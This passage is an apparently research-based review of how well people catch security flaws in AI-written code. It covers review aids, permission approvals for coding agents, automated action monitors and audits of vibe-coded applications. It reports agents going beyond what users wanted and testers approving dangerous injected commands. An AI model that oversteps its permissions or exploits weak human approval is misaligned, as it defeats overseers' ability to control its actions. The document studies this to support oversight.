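| Password in the log | 3% | 43% | 54% |

The first two rows show results for the same people in both reviews. The last two compare the group given ordinary instructions with the group asked only to look for security problems. That comparison assumes the two groups had about the same level of knowledge.

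Most of the people who could find the MD5 flaw or the password in the log would therefore have missed it in an ordinary review. Knowing that MD5 is weak helps only if a reviewer remembers it while looking at the line that uses it. In an ordinary review, people mostly ask whether the code works and is easy to read, and a line that uses MD5 can meet both standards. One reviewer who missed the password in the log admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security".

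The reasons people gave support this explanation. In the group with ordinary instructions, nine explanations for overlooking the password in the log mentioned a focus on other matters, and four mentioned a lack of knowledge. In the group asked to look for security problems, only one mentioned other matters, and four mentioned a lack of knowledge. For MD5, the most common reason in both groups was a lack of knowledge or experience, which a reminder to look for security problems can't fix.

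The one person who found the password in the log without a reminder worked at a bank that sends its staff warning emails about sensitive data in logs. Years of programming or a general security course would not necessarily provide such specific experience.

### From human-written code to AI suggestions

Reviewers probably need to know about a flaw to catch it in AI-written code too, because assistants produce many of the same flaws as people do. A reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is weak won't object to it, whoever wrote the line. Braz and colleagues also told reviewers to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, which is often true of a suggestion that a developer is about to accept.

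The detection rates are less likely to carry over. Developers who accept completions while writing a program may catch fewer flaws than these reviewers did, but people who review code labelled as AI-generated may spend longer on it, as participants did in the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues.

Most experiments with real AI-written code have not measured whether people catch flaws. For example, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 Master's students from security-related courses and 14 professionals two fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the fixes, all of which passed the relevant tests. Participants valued correctness, and they also favoured fixes that made clear how they removed the vulnerability, kept the program's functions intact and looked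 easy to install.

After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one of the two fixes. Most people ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix. Studying security evidently doesn't stop everyone from judging code by its author. But the experiment measured preferences, so it can't show whether people with more training were better at rejecting bad fixes.

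AI can also help people read code, but experience may not make using it less tiring. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI assistance raised the mental workload of reading code at every level of experience. People who knew Java well read more efficiently without AI, but the study found no evidence that the assistant added less to their workload than to other participants' (p = 0.83). Some participants described deliberately checking the AI's output against the code, which takes effort even for experts.

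### Why studies of experience disagree

| Study | Kind of experience | Link with security |
|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | Years of professional programming | Not significant |
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | How often people review code | Frequent reviewers found more flaws |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | How often people review code | Not significant |
| Jost and colleagues | Years of programming | Slightly more secure code |
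| Jost and colleagues | Security experience | Not significant |
| Bappy and colleagues | Starting work before or after AI tools spread | No reliable link |

The table contains no strong evidence that any one kind of experience helps people catch flaws. In the 2021 review experiment, each step up the scale for how often people reviewed code multiplied their odds of finding the flaw by about 2.6 (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 5.9). But only 66 people found the flaw, and the regression had 24 variables, enough that about one would look significant by chance. The 2022 experiment didn't reproduce the result for either of its flaws.

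The evidence that a habit of thinking about security helps people catch flaws is slightly better. People who said they actively considered vulnerabilities while coding were more likely to find the flaw in 2021 and the password in the log in 2022. The regression for MD5 showed no such link.

In a simple comparison, developers who had taken security courses were more likely to find the SQL injection (p = 0.03), but Braz and colleagues no longer found this association after adjusting for other factors. The courses may still have helped, because if a course works by getting people to consider vulnerabilities as they code, adjusting for that habit removes much of the course's effect.

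Poor measures of experience could also hide a real benefit. Most of these studies ask people about their own knowledge, and errors in the answers weaken any link with performance. If the errors are random:

observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between the answers and real knowledge

With a true correlation of 0.4 and answers that correlate 0.5 with real knowledge, researchers would see a correlation of only 0.2.

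In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students a 12-question quiz on web programming, then had them build a variant of tic-tac-toe with AI. Students with higher quiz scores had a clearly better understanding of their finished code. This result is about understanding rather than security, but it suggests that a short test of relevant knowledge may be more informative than asking about years of experience.

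Many of the studies are also too small to detect a moderate benefit. If trained reviewers find a certain flaw 60 per cent of the time and untrained ones 40 per cent, researchers would need nearly 200 people, half of them trained, for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. With 30 people, the chance is about 20 per cent. One step up the scale for years of professional programming multiplied the odds of detecting the password in the log by 0.98, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.42. This interval is consistent with experience making no difference, but also with a worthwhile benefit.

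Most of the evidence is against another possible explanation, that experts lose their advantage because they delegate more to an assistant. In the Stanford experiment, people with security experience copied less of the assistant's output than those without it on two tasks and about as much on the others. In the Gemini experiment, Jost and colleagues report that some participants with security experience examined the suggestions critically, while some with less relied on them more directly. One participant trusted Gemini's code because they knew too little about security to tell whether it was insecure.

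More likely, assistants make people's finished code more alike in accuracy. Some of the students who built the game had an agent that edited their files, and the others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. Students who knew more about web programming wrote more accurate code with the chatbot, but novices' code was as accurate as experts' with the agent.

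Something similar may happen with security. In the Gemini experiment, people without security experience scored slightly higher with the assistant than without it. If an assistant suggests bcrypt to everyone, already knowing about bcrypt is less of an advantage. The advantage should return when the assistant suggests something insecure, but a score for the whole program combines both cases. A manager who sees only the working programs people produce with an agent would also struggle to tell which of those people could check the code.

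### Whether assistants weaken the skill of checking

If developers need specific knowledge to catch flaws, it matters whether they still learn it when an assistant writes the code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, most of whom had coded for at least four years. The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution, and everyone could search the web. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

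The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01), or about 15 percentage points. The paper reports the difference as 17 per cent. The summary from Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, though its chart shows about 65 per cent without. The reported effect size implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points, so the loss could be small or very large.

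The AI group took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the group without AI, and the difference wasn't significant. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and had to work out the causes themselves. Shen and Tamkin think this is how the group without AI learned more. The researchers hadn't planned to compare types of question, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the gap in overall scores.

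Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Twelve people asked only about concepts, or asked for explanations as well as code. Their three patterns of use had average scores of 65 to 86 per cent, at least as high as the average for the group without AI. Another twelve left most of the coding or debugging to the assistant, and their patterns averaged 24 to 39 per cent. People chose how to use the assistant, so the high scorers may simply have been more interested in learning the library.

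InfoQ (2026) cites a critic, Tom Smykowski, who objected that the experiment is about learning something new, not programming ability in general. The objection is fair, since an hour with one unfamiliar library can't show whether experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. The quiz also had no questions about security. But safe and unsafe options often differ between libraries, as with the YAML loaders, and a developer who never learns how a library works is unlikely to notice that an assistant chose the unsafe one.

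People may also understand less of the particular code they have to check. In the game-building experiment by Balepur and colleagues, agent users produced more accurate websites in less time than chatbot users, but did much worse on questions about their own code (by more than 0.8 standard deviations). When they had to add features without the agent, they did little better than chatbot users, even though they started from more accurate code. Participants answered most questions without seeing their code, so the scores partly measure memory, whereas a reviewer can normally look at the code again.

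*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) measured memory more directly in an experiment with 55 students, 29 of whom used AI. Right after the session, 22 of the 26 students without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 14 of the 29 with it. In a later test, 12 of the AI users couldn't recall any line, compared with one student in the other group. People who forget a line can still find a flaw in it later, but they first have to work out again what the code does.

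Professional habits may be changing too. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code with a debugger less often and reviewed fewer pull requests. They also reported losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do. Reading less documentation could matter for security, since the warning about the unsafe signing library in the Stanford experiment was in its documentation. But developers reported practically no change in how much they found and fixed bugs, so they still get some practice.

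In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students worked with AI-generated programs that contained deliberate bugs, and many said this gave them practice in reading, tracing and repairing code. About 64 per cent said they understood their own code better than AI-generated code. These are self-reports, and practice with ordinary bugs may not teach people to notice code that works correctly but is open to attack.

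## Which aids help people find flaws before accepting code

With reminders, warnings and checklists, the reviewer still has to find the flaws. Other aids do part of the search by marking doubtful code, listing possible problems or offering alternatives. Some only make people stop and think.

People who catch more flaws with an aid may have become better at telling flawed code from sound code (a higher d′), or only more willing to reject any code. They may also simply be adopting the aid's verdict, trusting the aid instead of the code.

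### Marking doubtful code

A code assistant could mark the parts of a suggestion that are most likely to be wrong, much as a spell checker underlines words. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared two ways of choosing what to mark. They gave 30 programmers at a large technology company ten minutes to correct each of three flawed completions from a 2022 version of OpenAI's Codex.

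One version marked tokens that the model had given a low probability. (A token is the word, symbol or fragment that a model writes in one step.) Another marked tokens that people were likely to change. To find those, the researchers had six other programmers correct each completion, then marked whatever at least four of them had edited.

| | No marks | Low model probability | Likely to be edited |
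|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Marked tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens changed when unmarked | – | 23% | 47% |

Marking the tokens that were likely to be edited affected what people edited, while marking low-probability tokens had hardly any effect. People also finished significantly faster with the edit marks than with the probability marks (p = 0.003). The differences in tests passed were not significant.

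There is little sign that the marks drew attention away from the rest of the code. Unmarked tokens survived 87 per cent of the time in the version that marked likely edits. In the version without marks, tokens survived 79 per cent of the time, but that figure includes the tokens most in need of correction. Excluding those, using the published rates, gives about 87 per cent there too.

This was close to a best case, because other people had already corrected the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to new code. It would also learn from programmers who stop editing once their tests pass, and if they all left MD5 in place, their edits would give it no basis for marking it.

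Model probabilities have a different problem. They reflect how predictable a piece of code is, and insecure code can be very predictable. A common measure of a model's uncertainty at one step is entropy, calculated from the probability p of each possible token:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

A tool that marks uncertain tokens can miss security flaws, because a model can assign a high probability to insecure code. If a model gives four variable names a probability of 25 per cent each, the entropy is 2 bits, and the tool would mark the name even though any of the four would do. If the model then gives 97 per cent to a fast, unsuitable password hash and 3 per cent to a safer one, the entropy is only 0.19 bits, and the tool would leave the insecure hash unmarked.

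HiLDe, the assistant built by Anaya González and colleagues, corrects for this. A second model compares the alternatives at each step and assesses whether they would significantly change the program, for example by affecting its security. HiLDe then marks a few important choices and, when the user clicks on one, lists the alternatives with a short explanation of each.

The researchers had 18 people, mostly students, do two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that ran on the same model. They didn't tell anyone to focus on security. Code written with HiLDe averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities, against 3.89 with the ordinary assistant (p = 0.01). With HiLDe, people took about twice as long to accept a suggestion (76 seconds against 36), but they didn't find the work significantly more demanding.

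With the ordinary assistant, every solution to the password task used insecure hashing. HiLDe listed safer functions for the same line, and one participant who didn't usually think about security said seeing the options motivated them to pick a more secure one. People were about equally confident in their solutions with both assistants. Their code was more secure with HiLDe, so their confidence in it was somewhat better justified.

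HiLDe helped less when people settled for a partial fix. On the directory task from the Stanford experiment, they often chose a function that handles ".." in a path but not symbolic links, and nobody using HiLDe handled the links. One person using the ordinary assistant fully secured the path, after reading outside documentation.

HiLDe probably helped people recognise insecure choices, because it showed them a safer one and explained the difference. But the researchers counted only vulnerabilities and didn't count how often people needlessly changed sound code, so they can't rule out that participants also became more willing to change code in general.

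### People and AI critics together

An AI reviewer describes possible problems, and the person decides which are real. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to write such reviews. The researchers compared it with ordinary ChatGPT and with contractors who had a median of five years of Python experience.

Contractors created code with known bugs by inserting subtle ones into ChatGPT's answers. Both models caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors did, even though the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

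The models also raised many more false alarms and trivial complaints. CriticGPT could produce longer reviews that caught more bugs, but these also reported more invented ones, so the number of bugs caught is not enough to judge whether a review is useful.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so CriticGPT did most of the searching and the contractors filtered the results. Working this way gave them a higher d′, a measure of how well real bugs are distinguished from false alarms, than either had alone.

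In the directory task, one of the published examples, CriticGPT flagged a check of how a path starts as insecure. But most of the bugs were unrelated to security, and the programs were short. The contractors were also paid to assess each comment carefully, which a developer with a deadline may not do.

CriticGPT also found problems in answers that an earlier contractor had called flawless, though most of those answers weren't code. Second contractors who saw a CriticGPT review that raised a problem substantially lowered the rating in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for those who saw no review. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had raised a problem. People may also mark an answer down more readily after reading a criticism of it.

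### When the AI review comes first

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted issues, from duplicated code to logic errors. They did 24 reviews without AI, 24 starting from a GPT-4 review, and 24 starting from a complete list of the planted issues. The researchers wrote that list themselves but presented it as AI-generated, to imitate a much better tool.

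| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The GPT-4 reviews added mostly minor issues. In the regression, the odds ratio for finding a planted issue with a GPT-4 review was 1.0, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 to 2.0, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible. The differences in time and confidence were not significant.

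People who started from an AI review tended to comment on the places it had flagged. Each reviewer covered about as many lines as before, but their coverage overlapped more. If two colleagues start from the same AI review, the second is therefore likely to add less than if they had worked separately.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much searching people stopped doing. If an AI review contains a share *a* of the issues and people find a share *r* of the rest, then:

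share found = a + (1 − a) × r

The GPT-4 reviews contained 42 per cent of the planted issues on average. Without AI, people found half of the issues. If they had kept everything GPT-4 found and caught half of the rest, their total would have been 71 per cent. Their total was 50 per cent, so even if they kept all of GPT-4's findings, they caught only about 14 per cent of the rest. This comparison exaggerates the drop, because the issues GPT-4 missed were probably harder than average, but people do seem to have searched less.

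Current models find vulnerabilities far better than GPT-4 did, so it does less harm when people search less hard because they have an AI review. If the review contains 90 per cent of the flaws and people find 14 per cent of the rest, they catch about 91 per cent in total. Searching as hard as they would without AI would raise that only to 95 per cent. The AI would then find almost all the flaws that are caught, and developers would mostly be trusting its review.

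With the complete reviews, people kept nearly every issue on the list, which suggests they would accept a very good checker's findings. But every comment on the list was correct, so the experiment can't show how well people would spot an occasional false one.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an AI review only after the person has inspected the code. They did not test that order, and developers may not like it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred getting the AI's review at the start over asking it for help as they went, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

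*Enabling Secure Coding* (Amburi, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which 18 industry developers had to look for vulnerabilities alone before they could ask a chatbot running on GPT-4o-mini. The developers saw the AI as a useful second check, but the workshop had no comparison group, so it can't show whether searching alone first helped.

### AI reviewers in everyday use

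Developers do not adopt most of the code changes that AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6 per cent of the code suggestions from AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from people. The AI suggestions they adopted made the code longer and more complex.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which about 60 to 70 per cent of AI review comments stayed unresolved. Developers may have been filtering out false alarms, like the contractors at OpenAI, or ignoring real flaws. We can't tell from adoption rates, because they don't show which comments were right.

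The tools in these projects also varied in quality and have improved quickly. As recently as September 2025, Amro and Alalfi found in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* that Copilot's reviewer often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting and commented mostly on minor issues such as style.

Better detection doesn't necessarily make reviewing easier. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at one software company and found that those who used AI for reviews had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of proposed changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists reviewers' automation bias as a subject for future experiments.

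### Security warnings in the editor

Scanners can also warn developers in the editor, before the code reaches a reviewer. In *Closing the Gap* (2024), professional developers used DeepVulGuard on their companies' code. This editor add-on uses AI to detect vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. Only 53 per cent said they trusted its warnings, and 30 per cent said they had lost trust after frequent false alarms.

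According to *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), the 17 developers found 18 per cent of the tool's warnings and 25 per cent of its fixes useful without significant problems. The tool had raised fewer false alarms in the researchers' own tests, which used Python. Most of the developers worked in TypeScript or C#, which made up only 6 per cent of the tool's training data. The developers rated the suggested fixes 2 out of 5 for usefulness, often because a fix didn't suit their project. For example, the tool might write a new function to clean up user input when the project already had a library for that.

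False alarms become a bigger share of all warnings as the code improves. Suppose a scanner catches 80 per cent of flaws and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound code:

| Flawed pieces, of 1,000 | Real flaws flagged | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The scanner is equally good in both rows, but a developer with a better code assistant sees 12 false alarms for every real flaw and may start dismissing warnings without reading them. In a survey at Microsoft by Christakis and Bird, summarised in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), developers were willing to let a tool miss some flaws if it raised far fewer false alarms.

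Clear warnings also help. In a study of 30 open-source Java projects described in the same review, developers more often fixed warnings that gave enough context to understand the problem. Practitioners surveyed for *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) named false alarms and overstated risks as their most common problem with AI security tools. One reported that developers were "finally willing to look into findings" once there were fewer false alarms.

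These studies show what makes developers act on a warning, but not how many flaws they would have accepted without one. A scanner can alert people to a flaw they missed, but those who can't judge the warning themselves are relying on the scanner. An automatic fix also gives them more code to check. When Surikov had Claude models repair their own code, 15 to 22 per cent of the repairs introduced a new kind of scanner finding.

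### Checking examples instead of code

Saying what a program should do in one case is often easier than working out what its code will do. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) applies this in TiCoder, a tool that generates several versions of a function along with some tests, has the user judge whether each test is right, and discards the versions that conflict with the user's answers.

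Fifteen programmers looked for the one correct function among five suggestions. The other four were faulty code from GPT-3.5. Their success rate was 40 per cent unaided and 84 per cent when they first judged two tests as right or wrong (p = 0.001). Judging the tests also reduced mental effort and did not significantly change the time taken. Part of the gain came from having fewer suggestions to choose from, since the tests left only three or four.

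When people had to supply the expected result themselves, 64 per cent succeeded, which was not significantly better than working alone. One task was to find the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that was missing from a list. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrongly wrote 3.

The method could help people find some security flaws, though none of the bugs in this experiment were security flaws. A developer who would never think of testing the path `/safedir/../etc/passwd` could easily say, if asked, that a function restricted to `/safedir` shouldn't open it.

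The tool might never ask, however. TiCoder prefers tests that split the remaining suggestions evenly between those that pass and those that fail:

score = size of smaller group / size of larger group

If all five suggestions let the path out of the directory, they give the same result and the test score is zero. This is a serious weakness for security, because an insecure default is likely to appear in every suggestion. The method makes ordinary bugs, which differ from one suggestion to the next, much easier to detect.

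Comparing suggestions by eye has the same weakness. The ordinary assistant in the HiLDe experiment could show up to five complete versions of the code. These were often nearly identical, and five participants took the repetition as a sign that the code was correct, with one calling it "standard procedure". Even when a safer version was available, some people chose an insecure one because nothing explained the difference.

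Explaining alternatives doesn't always help either. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tested business users checking an AI's data analysis. Eight of nine participants who saw the AI's steps laid out clearly noticed one fairly obvious flaw, compared with only four of nine in a group that also saw alternative methods. Some participants found the alternatives too technical, but the groups were too small to show that the alternatives did harm.

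### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt people when they could accept an answer out of habit, for example by making them decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), on decisions unrelated to programming. According to the summary in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the study had 199 participants, and the designs reduced overreliance on the AI but didn't eliminate it, while explanations didn't reduce it.

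In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the most effective designs were often frustrating to use, and they may work less well on longer tasks. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some participants had to read a conversation and a document and write their own reply before seeing the AI's. They used less of the AI's text, but its errors still lowered the quality of their work.

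*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) applied the idea to code. In autumn 2025, 78 novices built a web application without AI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or with the same model and an "explanation gate". The gate blocked any large piece of AI-written code until the participant explained how it worked. A second model, GPT-4o, scored the explanation from 1 to 5 and responded to anything below 3 with guiding questions.

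Both AI groups did about equally well on the application. In a later 30-minute maintenance task without AI, 77 per cent of those who had used AI freely failed, compared with 39 per cent of those who had gone through the gate, which required them to explain the code. Explaining the code evidently left people better able to repair it.

The gate may be less effective at stopping insecure code, which this experiment didn't measure. Participants could pass by explaining why the code worked, and only the top two scores required them to mention unusual cases or limitations. Someone could correctly explain that a function compares the start of a path with `/safedir`, pass the gate and leave the flaw in the code. Asking how an attacker might misuse the code would be a better test, but only if the developer could answer the question and the model could mark the answer correctly.

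The kind of effort also matters. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) compared several ways of making learners work before they could use generated code. It advises against having them retype the code or repeatedly trace variable values, because they learn little from either. Guiding them through the problem step by step was more effective and no more mentally demanding than giving them the code.

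Experienced reviewers may learn to get through extra review steps without thinking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that they may type meaningless text into a required box, and that when the deadline is impossible, an extra step can leave less time for the most important cases. People who are merely slowed down may also become more suspicious of all code, sound or not.

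## Approving whole changes written by coding agents

A developer who accepts a completion has usually seen the code it adds. With a coding agent, the developer may instead approve a plan, a series of permission requests, a summary, some test results or a diff (a display of the lines added and removed). A developer can approve all of these while reading very little code.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. According to a model that read the transcripts, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Choosing a password hash or a YAML loader is usually a decision about how, so the agent makes most of these choices unless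 the developer steps in.

### One flaw from request to release

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, describe a real application in which an agent had added a check for a valid key, but only for new web addresses. Eleven older ones stayed open to anyone. In outline:

```javascript
app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router)   // new: needs a key
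app.post('/extract-frames-scene', handler)     // old: no key needed
app.post('/whisper-transcribe', handler)       // old: no key needed
```

Suppose a developer had asked for this feature and supervised the agent in the usual way. The steps below are invented, but the flaw is the real one:

| Step | What the developer sees | Chance to notice the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Their own prompt | They could ask for a key on every address |
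| Plan | "Add a key check to the new API" | They could ask about the existing addresses |
| Permissions | Requests to edit files and run tests | Small, since each request is reasonable |
| Tests | Calls with a key work, and calls without one fail | Only if a test calls an old address |
| Summary | "Added API key authentication. All tests pass." | They could ask what the check leaves out |
| Diff | The new check and the new addresses | Small, since the old lines haven't changed |
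| Colleague's review | The same diff | Only if the colleague opens the rest of the code |
| After release | A working application | Someone calls an old address without a key |

A developer who read every changed line might still see only sound code, because a diff omits most unchanged lines. The developer has better chances to catch the problem early on, but only if they remember the old addresses. Deng and colleagues attribute 110 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities they found to incomplete changes of this kind.

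Other flaws would be obvious to anyone who opened the file, even without security knowledge. In another application, the login code included a comment to add password verification later and, for now, "just log them in". The application went online with the verification still missing, so either nobody read the code or somebody read it and forgot to add the check.

### What approval rates show

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

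These approval rates are weak evidence of how carefully users review requests. If 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 per cent and someone who never looks approves 100 per cent. Users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people also reject plans because they have changed their minds or wanted something else.

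Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through the session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. An automated check, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands. If they rejected 3 per cent of them, the rate at which ordinary users reject all requests, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. The programmers who judged assertions for Kaufman and colleagues had a similar d′ but leaned much less towards approval. If the 3 per cent figure holds for the testers, their main problem was that they approved almost everything.

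The testers rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason for the drop, though the people who get through 50 requests may also be the ones who click fastest. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the test to justify making the automated check the default.

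A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission requests switched off, so users were not approving each step. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, writes that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. The share passes 40 per cent by a user's 750th session, according to Blockchain News. Growing trust may explain the rise. But manual approval was the default, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, suggests that some people may have changed the setting to suit them as they got to know the product.

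Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may watch more closely, but the difference could also arise because users who have switched approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while those who approve every action can refuse one.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The check looks for actions such as deleting data or sending secrets elsewhere. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand.

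The check does not catch insecure code, because edits to files inside the project go ahead without it. Anthropic exempts these edits on the grounds that developers can review them later. An agent can therefore write code that hashes passwords with MD5 without triggering the check, and a user who once had to approve each edit now sees that code only by opening the diff.

### What professionals check

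For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 more between August and October 2025. All 13 kept some control over the work. For example, two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once.

Whether the developers read the code depended on how well they knew the subject. Nine worked within their own expertise and reviewed every change. Three let an agent write code in an area they didn't know well, and they mostly judged it by what the program did. One of these three, who was building a login system, went through the agent's plan carefully and tested the result on screen but did not review the diffs.

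This pattern is tentative because it comes from only 13 people, and having researchers present probably made everyone more careful. It is still worrying, because a developer working on something unfamiliar is the least likely to know which defaults are unsafe. In the survey, only seven people mentioned security-critical code when describing what agents were good or bad for. Five thought agents were unsuitable for it, and two thought they were suitable.

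Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who build software mainly by prompting, with equal numbers of professionals, novices and people who don't program. The three groups had similar opinions of AI-generated code and agreed that it can look correct and still be wrong, but they handled it differently. About 45 per cent of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who never did were non-programmers. When something broke, non-programmers were also more likely than professionals to prompt the AI again instead of debugging the code.

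In Anthropic's session data, people in other occupations succeeded almost as often as those in software jobs when they produced code (29 per cent of sessions, compared with 34 per cent, on its strict measure). These figures are weak evidence against the previous point, because the measure relies on signs such as passing tests, saved changes and the user's own confirmation. The application with eleven open addresses could easily have counted as a success.

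### Applications built without reading the code

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for accepting AI-generated code with little inspection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that people now also use the term for almost any programming by conversation. This broader use partly explains why studies disagree about how much vibe coders check.

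*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) sorts 132 descriptions, from sources such as blogs and forums, of how people checked their code. In 36 per cent, people skipped checks, and in 18 per cent they simply trusted the code. In 29 per cent they tested or edited it by hand, and in 10 per cent they asked the AI to check its own work. By contrast, everyone observed for *Vibe coding* (2025) looked at the code often, though only lightly. One viewer of a recorded session objected that "code review is not vibe coding".

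*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) is more reassuring, since human review appears in 108 of its 151 sources and testing in 109. However, these sources may recommend checks that their readers don't carry out.

Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 public projects in which AI had written at least 90 per cent of the code, then audited 200 that were running online. They found at least one vulnerability in 182 of them, and rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. Two people with security expertise confirmed each vulnerability, so these counts are much more reliable than raw scanner warnings.

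The most common problem, found in 64 per cent of the applications, was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't. In a typical case, the application's owner logs in, sees the right records and has no reason to try opening someone else's.

The audit had no comparison group of hand-written applications, so it can't show how much of this insecurity comes from AI. It also can't show what the owners checked. But the median project had about 8,250 lines of code and went from first to last change in about eight days, which left little time for a careful review.

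### Agent-written pull requests

In shared projects, an agent's work often arrives as a pull request, which someone has to merge before it becomes part of the code. Three studies of these requests use the same collection, AIDev, so they don't confirm one another independently. AIDev has 33,596 agent-written pull requests from popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Nearly all date from the first seven months of 2025, so the agents are old by now.

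Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, compared how often projects merged different kinds of request:

| Author | Security-related | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| Human | 79.2% | 83.5% |

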